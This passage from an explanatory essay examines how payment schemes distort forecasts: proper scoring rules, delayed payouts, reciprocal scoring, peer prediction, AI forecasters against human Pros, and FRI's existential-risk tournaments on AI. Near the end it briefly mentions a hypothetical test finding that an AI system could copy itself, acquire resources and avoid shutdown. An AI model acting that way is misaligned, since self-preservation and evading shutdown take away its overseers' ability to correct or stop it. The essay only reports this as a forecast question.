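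In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves "no" after a year. If the event happens, the forecasts from those two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who reports p for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards has an expected loss of

0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52)p²,

which is lowest when p is about 74%, although she believes 10%. Their more extreme example is an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question. By the same method the best report is about 88%, not the 99.86% that the paper prints. Sempere and Lawsen also define a proper version of the score.

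Delay can distort reports even under a better rule. On another platform, CSET-Foretell, a highly ranked forecaster commented on a question about antitrust suits against technology companies. He said a "yes" would earn him a lot of points, while a "no" would probably take five years, by which time he wouldn't care.

Forecasters who underestimate the risk of human extinction can't be penalised for it, because nobody would be left to score their forecasts if it happened. If it doesn't happen, the best score goes to whoever reported 0%. A forecaster who believes the risk is 10% would therefore get the most points by reporting 0%, and a leaderboard for such questions would rank people by how low their forecasts were. Many forecasters probably answer honestly anyway, even though the points give them no reason to.

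Contests also discourage people from explaining their forecasts. Metaculus ran a tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes. After the first round drew few forecasts, it required at least three comments from each participant, but participants still knew that sharing an insight would reduce their expected winnings. Sempere and Lawsen found that the ten highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus commented on a median of 9% of the questions they answered. Long-range forecasts about AI can't be checked for years, so the reasoning behind them is often more useful than the number.

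### AI forecasters against people in 2026

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Under the rules for the summer season (Metaculus, 2026), bots can enter the Cup but can't win prize money. A high place is still good publicity for a company that sells forecasts, so developers have reason to care about rank.

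In the spring Cup, people took the first two places and an AI took third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says a season has about fifty questions and attributes much of the result to luck. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. Places in the Cup also depend on how many questions entrants answer. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring, but it also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

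The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. In July, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 in a test of equal accuracy, so the data gave almost no reason to reject equality. But the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so FRI has to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems, and it warns that this becomes less reliable over time.

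Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and critics suspect that AI systems do well on these by copying the price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites an earlier FRI finding that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter. *The Copier Line* calculates that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than they would have by repeating the market price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it.

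Metaculus's FutureEval series allows a more direct comparison, because a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answers the same questions as the bots in the same season. The table shows how a team of the ten best bots scored against the Pros. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bots' points per question against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
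| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | two-sided p = 0.935 |

The figures up to spring 2026 come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the last comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). On a yes-or-no question, a gap of 20 points is roughly the difference between giving 73% and 60% to what happened, and a gap of 0.26 is roughly the difference between 60.2% and 60%. The p-value of 0.935 means that if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 93.5% of the time. The teams could still differ by a few points, because a sample of this size could miss a difference that small.

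Wilson also ranked the bots and Pros individually. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. The average bot is much weaker than the best ones, and a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points worse than the Pros. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI could overtake its Pros by mid-2027. In the summer results, the best bots were already close to doing so.

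### What is still worth paying people for

Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while an AI forecast from the company FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. An organiser who only wants accurate numbers on questions that resolve within months has little reason to pay a large panel of forecasters.

People paid for accuracy are likely to consult an AI forecaster, since skilled forecasters already do. If the AI forecasts better than they do, copying its answer is the best way to earn the money. The organiser of a survey meant to find out what AI experts believe would then be paying many of them to report one AI's forecast, and might mistake their agreement for independent evidence.

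These results are also weak evidence about how well AI systems can forecast AI in 2040. The Cup covers about four months, and Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgment still has an edge over periods of years, though nobody has been able to test this rigorously. Policy questions about AI are often conditional, such as how likely an accident is if a government requires licences for large models. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when FRI tested them about a year earlier, and that the experts consulted for the article still rated them below top superforecasters on such questions.

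For these questions, an organiser who already pays experts for their time could also pay them to explain each forecast in writing, so that other forecasters, human or machine, could check and use the explanations. Experts who aren't competing for a prize lose nothing by sharing what they know.

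## Reciprocal scoring: paying people to predict each other

Contests and laboratory schemes score forecasts against outcomes, but many important questions about AI won't be resolved for decades, if ever. Reciprocal scoring instead pays forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. This solves only some of the problems with paying for forecasts of distant or catastrophic events.

### Why paying on the outcome fails

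A long wait doesn't in itself make lying profitable. If an organiser scores every forecast in 2040, the delay reduces the value of all the possible payments in the same proportion, so the honest report is still the best one. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, makes the same point about questions that an organiser has only a small chance of ever checking. But the delay greatly weakens the incentive to be honest. Someone who discounts money by 10% a year values a dollar paid in fourteen years at about 26 cents, so penalties that were already small fall to about a quarter of their value.

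Forecasters can gain by misreporting their beliefs when the payment date depends on the answer. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) illustrates this with a best-of-three match in which Alice has won the first game. If she wins the second, the question "Will Alice win the match?" resolves "yes" at once, but it can resolve "no" only after a third game. A forecaster who prefers earlier money cares more about scoring well if Alice wins early, so the forecaster does best by reporting a probability higher than they believe. If the question were about Alice's opponent, who can lose early but not win early, the forecaster would do best by reporting a probability that is too low.

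Hoga and Lehmann show that this distortion affects every strictly proper scoring rule. Many questions about AI have the same form. They find strong evidence in data from a forecasting tournament that forecasters respond to the incentive, and conclude that existing forecasts of such events probably overstate the chance that they happen early.

The same reasoning applies whenever money is worth more in one future than in another. Let w be the value of a dollar to the forecaster if the event happens, divided by its value if it doesn't. If she believes p and reports r, her expected quadratic loss is wp(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which is lowest at

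r = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

The odds she reports are w times the odds she believes. For a belief of 25%, the formula gives these reports:

| What the forecaster expects | Value of a dollar if the event happens, relative to if it doesn't | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| Money is worth the same either way | 1 | 25% |
| Half of the probability falls soon, when a dollar is worth twice as much as at the deadline | 1.5 | 33% |
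| The event costs her her job | 3 | 50% |
| The event makes her rich | 1/3 | 10% |
| The event leaves nobody to pay or be paid | 0 | 0% |

The last row is the extreme case, but the problem also arises in business. Lehmann gives the example of an employee who estimates the chance that her firm will go bankrupt next quarter. She will collect her payment only if the firm survives, so she does best to report zero.

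This distortion depends only on the ratio between the two values, so unlike the effect of risk aversion, it doesn't shrink when the payment is small.

Changing the payment scheme doesn't help either. In *Identification of misreported beliefs*, the economist Elias Tsakas explains that, as theorists have known for decades, a person's choices among bets can't reveal her beliefs unless we assume that money is worth the same to her whatever happens. Suppose one panellist believes 25% and expects the event to make her rich, as in the table. Another believes 10% and values money equally either way. Both value a dollar paid if the event doesn't happen as much as nine dollars paid if it does, so they rank all bets in the same order. The Brier payment, the BDM mechanism and the binarized rule all amount to choices among bets, so both panellists will report 10% under all of them.

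Tsakas proposes a test that can at least show the direction of the distortion. After a panellist forecasts whether a team will pass a benchmark, the organiser offers her a choice of two coin tosses, which decide whether she gets a prize and whether the team gets a grant that would make success somewhat more likely. In the first toss, either she gets the prize and the team gets the grant, or neither gets anything. In the second, either she gets the prize or the team gets the grant, but not both. If the prize is worth more to her when the team succeeds, she will prefer the first toss, which shows that she reported too high a probability. If she prefers the second, she reported too low a probability. For a catastrophe, the organiser would need an action that lowers the risk, such as a donation to safety research, and would interpret her choices the other way round.

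Experts may also care about what someone does with their forecast. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, describes a mayor who uses a rain forecast to choose between the town park and a banquet hall, and a forecaster who is related to the hall's owner. Suppose an official will require licences for large AI models if an expert puts the chance of a serious accident at 10% or more. An expert who believes 12%, but whose employer would need a licence, can report 9%. Under a quadratic payment of up to $100, this costs her nine cents on average. An expert who believes 8% and wants regulation can report 10% at an average cost of four cents.

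Boutilier's remedy is a payment that offsets the expert's interest in the decision, so that her total gain from any report follows a proper scoring rule. The official would have to pay the first expert about as much as the licences would cost her, so he would need to know that amount. If he knows it only roughly, the payment can limit her gain from misreporting but can't eliminate it.

### How reciprocal scoring works

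Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, replace the outcome with the forecasts of a second group.

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate.
2. Members of each team research the question, discuss it among themselves and report their own forecasts.
3. The organiser takes the median report of each team.
4. He pays each forecaster according to the squared distance between her report and the other team's median, with more money for a smaller distance.

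If the other team's median is 7%, a forecaster who reported 6% has a squared error of 0.0001 and one who reported 4% has a squared error of 0.0009. The organiser can pay them both the next day, which solves the problems of delay, catastrophe and money whose value depends on what AI does later. But it doesn't remove a forecaster's stake in the decision, since the expert whose employer would need a licence can still move her report below 10% at little cost.

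The method also suits questions about policies that may never be adopted. A forecaster might expect more AI accidents in a world with licences only because governments introduce licences when AI looks dangerous. Karger and colleagues therefore ask for one forecast of the world as it is, and another that assumes the government adopts the policy immediately and nothing else changes. The difference is the policy's estimated effect. If the government doesn't adopt the policy, there will be no outcome to check the second forecast against, but the organiser can still compare it with another team's.

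### Study 1

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested whether forecasts are less accurate when they aren't scored against the outcome. They recruited 1,479 people on Prolific, a site for online studies, and kept 1,284 after excluding those who rushed, failed checks or gave impossible answers. Participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. For each they gave five numbers, from a low one that they thought the result had a 5% chance of falling below to a high one with a 95% chance.

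Karger and colleagues randomly assigned participants to three groups. All of them earned $5, and five people in each group won another $100. In the first group, the prizes went to those whose forecasts were closest to the outcomes. In the second, they went to those whose forecasts were closest to a superforecaster panel's forecasts. In the control group, a lottery decided the winners. The 17 superforecasters on the panel competed for prizes based on the outcomes.

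| Group | People | Error of the middle forecast | Error of all five forecasts | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

All the figures are medians. Errors are standardised using the control group's average and standard deviation, so a more negative number means greater accuracy. On the middle forecast, the main measure, the two incentivised groups were almost equally accurate (p = 0.40), and the reciprocal scoring group was more accurate than the control group (p = 0.001).

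On the second measure, the group scored on outcomes did better than the reciprocal group (p = 0.03). But that measure adds up the squared distances of all five numbers from the result, so it favours people who put their numbers close together, whether or not they have good reason to be sure. The typical range in the group scored on outcomes was narrower on eight of the ten questions and the same on the other two, so its better score may not reflect better forecasting.

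Some of the improvement over the control group may come from the instructions and not from the payment. The control group was told to judge naturally, as if talking with friends, while the other two groups were told that the study was looking for new superforecasters.

Lehmann also points out that Study 1 didn't test the method as designed, with two teams predicting each other. The participants predicted the forecasts of a panel of experts, and the instructions told them that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. The study shows that online workers forecast about as well when they try to predict a good substitute for the truth as when they try to predict the truth, but it doesn't show what happens when the substitute is another team that is also trying to guess what its rivals will say.

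### Why predicting skilled peers might lead to the truth

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* summarises the argument for reciprocal scoring. If forecasters all expect each other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer becomes a Schelling point, which is a choice that people who can't communicate make because each expects the others to make it.

Karger and colleagues test the argument on an example. Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. If all three give the same answer, none of them gains by switching alone, so each answer is an equilibrium, including zero.

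The lazy equilibria disappear if Bob and Charlie know that at least one forecaster always does the work, and if everyone expects serious work to lead to the same answer. Bob and Charlie then have to do the work too, because no other answer can match Anna's.

For AI, the second assumption is weaker. LEAP's experts disagreed widely even on the well-defined question about the Millennium Prize Problems. An expert who knows this has little reason to think that a week of honest research will bring her forecast to the other team's median.

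### What happens to a dissenter

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by some date and expects the other team's median to be 3%. Under reciprocal scoring, she expects a squared error of 0.09² = 0.0081 if she reports 12% and zero if she reports 3%. Under the Brier score, she would instead expect a squared error 0.0081 higher if she reported 3% than if she reported 12%. Reciprocal scoring therefore rewards her for reporting a dissenting view only if she expects the others to reach it too.

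If a forecaster thinks the other team's median will be 12% with probability q and 3% otherwise, her best report is 3% plus q times nine percentage points. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to raise q. Suppose her view rests on an untranslated article that each member of the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding. The chance that nobody finds it is 0.5% in a team of 50 but 28% in a team of 12. With the team of 12, q is therefore at most 72% and her best report is at most about 9.5%. Even this is optimistic, because whoever finds the article also has to persuade about half the team before the median moves much.

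Shared information can also push even careful forecasters away from reporting what they believe. Suppose every panellist has seen a published estimate of 3% and gives it the same weight as her own research. One panellist's research points to 21%, so she believes 12%. She also expects the others' research to point to 12% on average, which they will average with the published 3% to reach 7.5%. If they report what they believe, she should report 7.5%. If they reason as she does, she should expect them to report about 5.25% and report that herself. Each further round of reasoning halves the remaining distance to 3%. If all the panellists care only about the prize and follow this reasoning to the end, they all report the published estimate and the organiser learns nothing from their research.

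In 2014 Bo Waggoner and Yiling Chen proved more generally that paying people to agree elicits only what they all know already. Karger and colleagues' formal model avoids this problem by assuming that forecasters have no prior information in common and that they care to some extent about being right as well as about the prize. The second assumption helps even when the first is false. If all the panellists in the example cared equally about being right and about the prize, the one who believed 12% would report 9%.

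### Study 2

In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues ran the method with two teams of about a dozen forecasters who had excelled in earlier forecasting work. Over two weeks the teams estimated how many people in the United States would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how many would die under each of eleven policies and two combinations of policies. For the first four days, forecasters worked alone and couldn't see their teammates' answers. Each then earned a bonus that depended on the average squared distance between her forecasts and the other team's medians.

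The teams agreed closely on which policies would save the most lives in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Both ranked a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order first, estimating that it would prevent more than 40,000 deaths. They expected a $20 billion vaccine prize to prevent almost no deaths that year.

Later research supports some of these rankings, finding weak effects for bans on large gatherings and for contact tracing, as the teams had expected. But several studies found little evidence that stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy, worked. Karger and colleagues reply that the order they described was stricter than most real ones.

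The estimates of total deaths, which can be checked against the outcome, were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and the typical forecaster put only a 5% chance on more than 300,000. The count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. The two teams had never communicated, but they had read the same kinds of epidemiological models and news reports, so agreement between them was weak evidence that either was right.

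In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 respondents said they had always reported what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes reported something else, and that the difference was about 15% on average. The most common reason, given by seven people, was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong. Four people suspected that the other team was biased, and three had information that the other team might lack. Some participants may have said they always reported their beliefs because the organisers hoped for that answer, so the survey probably doesn't exaggerate the problem.

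### Errors the whole group shares

The best response to the worry about shared bias comes from Study 1, in which people who predicted superforecasters did as well as people who predicted outcomes. Superforecasters have been well calibrated on many kinds of questions, and if the other team has no known bias, a forecaster can't profit by guessing which way it errs. Lehmann also cites Atanasov and colleagues (2025), who found that for low-probability events, scoring people against their peers' combined forecasts made them more accurate than paying a flat fee did, and about as accurate as using the Brier score did.

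This reply is convincing for short-term questions with plenty of data. In Study 1, participants had a link to historical figures for each question, and the outcome would be known in less than four weeks. The superforecasters they predicted had a reason to be right about that outcome. Nobody can offer a panel the same reason to be right about AI in 2040, and a good record on temperatures and oil prices is weak evidence that the panel has no blind spot about AI. Most forecasters in FRI's 2022 tournament on existential risk, which also used reciprocal scoring, shared such a blind spot and underestimated AI progress.

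Accuracy in predicting peers may also reveal little about the accuracy of a person's own views, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), an expert survey on computers that might have subjective experiences. The survey scored participants on two questions about what their peers would answer. The scores had little connection with most of the views participants held, though the better predictors expected digital minds to multiply faster.

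Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. They call reciprocal scoring a silver standard and scoring against outcomes the gold standard, and propose using both. Forecasters would predict an event and also predict the other team's median forecast of it. On questions that resolve within a few years, researchers could then measure how quickly the two kinds of accuracy diverge. Karger and colleagues expect reciprocal forecasts to lose accuracy more slowly over long horizons, but this is a conjecture. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still describes extending methods based on track records to long-range questions as an open problem.

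Asking for both numbers also lets panellists record their disagreement. The panellist in the earlier example could report 12% as her own belief and 3% as her prediction of the other team. The organiser would pay her for the prediction and learn from the gap that she knows, or thinks she knows, something the others don't. But she would receive at most a flat fee for the 12%, however accurate it proved.

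### Bayesian truth serum and peer prediction

Reciprocal scoring is one of several ways to pay people for answers nobody can check. The best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Respondents choose an answer and predict what share of the others will choose each answer. They earn money for accurate predictions and for choosing an answer that is more common than the group predicted.

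Suppose an organiser asks experts whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is above 10%, and 30% say yes although everyone predicted 15%. A yes scores the natural logarithm of 30/15, or 0.69, and a no scores the natural logarithm of 70/85, or −0.19. A minority view can therefore score higher than the majority view, which is difficult under reciprocal scoring when the majority is easy to predict.

Honest answers earn more on average under this scheme because people's own opinions are evidence about how common those opinions are. Someone who privately thinks the risk is high should expect more people to agree with her than the average respondent predicts. This argument assumes a common prior, meaning that everyone started with the same expectations about the spread of opinion and now differs only because of private evidence. AI experts may not meet this condition. A safety researcher whose colleagues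 all worry about catastrophe may think that most experts do, and if many researchers like her predict a large yes vote, yes answers can turn out less common than predicted and earn a low score. The scheme also rewards answers that are more common than predicted, whether or not they are true, so a mistake that has recently spread can score well.

Peer prediction, in its original form, asks each person for only one report. The organiser uses it to forecast what another person will report, then scores that forecast. Suppose two experts each test an AI model and find it "dangerous" or "safe". The organiser knows that if one finds danger, the other will find it 60% of the time, and that if one finds the model safe, the other will find danger 10% of the time. When the first expert reports "dangerous", the organiser forecasts a 60% chance that the second will too, and gives the first expert the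 forecast's Brier score against the second's report. If the first expert did find danger and the second is honest, the first expects a loss of 0.24 from telling the truth and 0.49 from lying.

The organiser needs to know the common prior to set those percentages. Honesty is also only one of the equilibria. If both experts agree to always report "safe", each loses 0.01, compared with an average of 0.12 if both are honest. Reciprocal scoring has the same weakness, so Karger and colleagues recommend keeping the teams' membership secret and monitoring how people reach their forecasts.

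These schemes can also discourage expertise. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) gives the example of asking which US state is closest to Africa. The answer is Maine, but most people say Florida, so an expert who expects to be compared with them has a reason to say Florida too. The paper calls information that is easy to get and agree on a "cheap signal". For example, students grading each other's essays agree more about grammar than about content, so paying them for agreement steers them toward checking the grammar. For a panel of AI experts, a well-known benchmark score or a published median forecast could be a cheap signal.

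Prelec and colleagues later used the idea behind the truth serum to find the right answer in such cases. People who say Florida expect nearly everyone to agree, and people who know about Maine also expect most others to say Florida. Maine therefore gets more votes than the group predicted, and the method selects it. Kong and Schoenebeck pay experts to predict the answers of less informed people as well as give their own. This relies on experts knowing what others believe, which is reasonable for Maine. The approach is harder to apply to AI catastrophe, where both sides think they understand the other's mistake.

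Lehmann reviewed more than 25 of these schemes and concluded that he couldn't yet recommend them for practical use, because the evidence that they work is sparse and weak. Most are also too complicated to explain to participants. Reciprocal scoring is one of the few that an organiser can explain in a sentence, and Lehmann calls the results of Karger and colleagues' two studies very promising.

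## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) to test whether payment and argument together could bring experts and skilled forecasters to agree about threats to humanity. The tournament covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Until then, people who wanted a number for the danger from AI often cited one person's estimate. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's long-term potential within about a century at 10%.

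### Who took part and how FRI paid them

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI. About 500 people had applied, and FRI's analysts chose the experts based on their publications and work history.

In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), an interview, FRI's research director Ezra Karger describes four stages:

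1. Forecasters gave probabilities and written reasons without seeing anyone else's.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion.
3. FRI merged these into mixed teams, which discussed the questions again.
4. Each team saw the forecasts of other teams and could revise once more.

All participants answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. The payment method depended on the kind of answer.

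| What forecasters gave | What FRI paid for |
|---|---|
| Short-run forecasts | Accuracy under a proper scoring rule, with bonuses held in escrow for 2024 and 2030 |
| Their own long-run probabilities | Nothing |
| Predictions of what superforecasters and experts would say on the same long-run questions | Closeness to those groups' answers (reciprocal scoring) |
| Written reasons | Cash prizes, which went to the people whose teammates found them most useful |

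The probabilities that FRI mainly reports for 2050 and 2100 come from the second row, so nobody was paid for their accuracy. Dissenters could therefore report what they believed without losing money. Payment may still have helped indirectly, since predicting what well-informed people will say takes some thought about the question. But every participant worked under the same scheme, so the tournament can't show how much difference the money made.

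### The forecasts

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives the final medians below. An AI catastrophe meant AI killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction meant AI reducing the population below 5,000.

| Event and date | Superforecasters (88 people) | AI experts (30 for catastrophe, 29 for extinction) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
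| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' probability of extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', but their probability of extinction by 2100 is only eight times as high. In percentage points, the gap grows from about 0.02 to 2.6. Karger says that the right measure depends on the use. A cost-benefit analysis multiplies the probability by the size of the loss, so an eightfold difference in probability produces an eightfold difference in expected loss. A government that wants to keep the risk of catastrophe below 5% would have to act if the experts are right but not if the superforecasters are.

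The groups were closer on how fast AI would advance. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, which FRI defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. They differed much more about the consequences. The experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2 to 3%.

Despite this, both groups put AI first when FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. The superforecasters' probability for AI was small, at 0.38%, but they gave nuclear war only 0.074%.

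### What months of argument changed

In the first stage, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.5% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. By the end, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The gap in percentage points had roughly halved, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

Karger puts little weight on even this much convergence. The change is statistically significant only if each forecast counts as independent, which is doubtful for people who had argued in teams for months. News about AI safety may also have changed the experts' forecasts. Before the end, 51% of the experts left, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and a median can fall when worried people leave, even if nobody changes their mind. Karger thinks that those who left would not have changed their forecasts much had they stayed. Karger,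 Rosenberg and colleagues conclude in the peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), that neither side materially moved the other.

The prizes for written reasons led participants to write over five million words, of uneven quality. In some exchanges, an expert cited Ord's book, a superforecaster replied that it was just one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion ended there. In others, someone pointed out a fact that a teammate had missed, and the teammate revised their forecast. Some participants later wrote that people were making less effort by the time the two groups met, and that comment threads were poorly suited to such a complicated argument.

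Good discussion would not have guaranteed agreement, though. Under Bayes' rule, people who interpret a piece of evidence the same way multiply their odds by the same factor. Suppose two people put the probability that AI will cause extinction at 0.5% and 6%, and both learn something that is twice as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. They should now believe about 1% and 11%, which widens the gap between them from 5.5 to about 10 percentage points. Sharing evidence closes a gap only to the extent that one side had evidence the other lacked.

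### Why the gap persisted

The tournament was best designed to test whether the experts and superforecasters disagreed because they had different information, and the results count against that explanation. If the experts' estimates had rested mainly on facts the superforecasters didn't know, the superforecasters' median should have risen after months of reading the experts' reasons, but it fell. The experts turned out to be better informed about AI progress. However, when FRI compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, their short-run forecasts hardly differed.

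Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive also explain little of the disagreement. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or an equally profound change, would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times as high. These medians cover only people who answered the later survey, about 20 of whom were AI experts.

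**Different priors**, the beliefs people hold before they consider the evidence at hand, fit the data better. Participants who gave high probabilities to one kind of catastrophe tended to give high probabilities to the others, which suggests a general view of how fragile the world is. Karger points out that this may not be just temperament, since someone may reasonably think that better AI will also make biological attacks or nuclear war more likely.

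Karger and colleagues offer a psychological explanation. On distant questions, people look for evidence that confirms what they already think because they don't expect to be embarrassed by the outcome. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. The evidence is suggestive, but anyone with good reason to think the danger is decades away would show the same pattern of forecasts. Superforecasters could also have been looking for evidence to confirm their view that dramatic things rarely happen.

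The selection of the experts probably matters too. FRI's experts were volunteers willing to spend months on a forecasting project, and Karger calls them a convenience sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider AI a leading threat to humanity, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Selection could also have had the opposite effect. The most worried researchers may have been too busy to take part, and three superforecasters told Karger that they were staying out because they thought the experts were wrong. High estimates also appear outside this sample. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, authors at AI conferences gave a median of 5% for an outcome like extinction.

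Different use of small numbers could in principle explain the entire gap, but the experts' other answers don't fit a constant pull toward 50%. Under Zihlmann's straight-line model, an expert who believed the risk was zero would report 3% with a weight of only 0.06 on the 50% default, less than half of the smallest weight he measured. That weight would keep every report at 3% or higher, yet the same experts gave a median of 0.02% for extinction by 2030. The experts and the superforecasters also both gave about 0.004% for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, so the experts could write very small numbers when they had a reason to.

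The scale can still shift everyone's answers up or down. Members of the public whom FRI recruited online gave a median probability of 2% for human extinction from AI by 2100, then one in 30 million after seeing the odds of some familiar rare events. When FRI removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number left on it. As of September 2024, FRI had not tried this on the experts or superforecasters.

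### A second attempt with 22 people

One criticism of the XPT was that participants had too many topics to engage seriously with any of them. In April and May 2023 FRI therefore brought together 22 people to discuss only AI. It calls the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Nine superforecasters and two experts who had given very low probabilities in the tournament formed the sceptical group. The other 11 were experts worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and people in the effective altruism community had recommended these 11.

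Over eight weeks the participants read background material, held video calls and forecast dozens of questions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because of policymakers' and the public's attention to AI risk since the release of GPT-4, which was unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Both groups could summarise each other's case well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

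The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) then asked participants what could change their minds. Participants proposed events that might happen by 2030, estimated how likely each was, and said how likely they would think a catastrophe was if the event happened and if it didn't. FRI used these answers to calculate how much each question could be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. FRI estimated that the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

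The sceptics thought such a finding only about 1% likely and said it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, so any narrowing of the gap would have to come mostly from the concerned group lowering its estimate if no such finding appeared by 2030. AI's near-term economic effects and progress on many AI capabilities, which people argue about more often, were even weaker tests.

These calculations may understate how much events could change forecasters' beliefs. FRI asked about one question at a time, because 30 questions have over a billion possible combinations of answers. Several surprises in the same direction might move someone far more than the sum of their separate estimates implies. Nobody knows whether people can predict how their own beliefs will change.

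The two groups agreed on some large matters. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. For the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human wellbeing. The sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future much later, with a median date of 2450 compared with the concerned group's 2045.

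The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed because they reasoned from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. A payment scheme can reward good forecasting from either starting point, but it can't settle which one is right for AI.

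### What had happened by mid-2025

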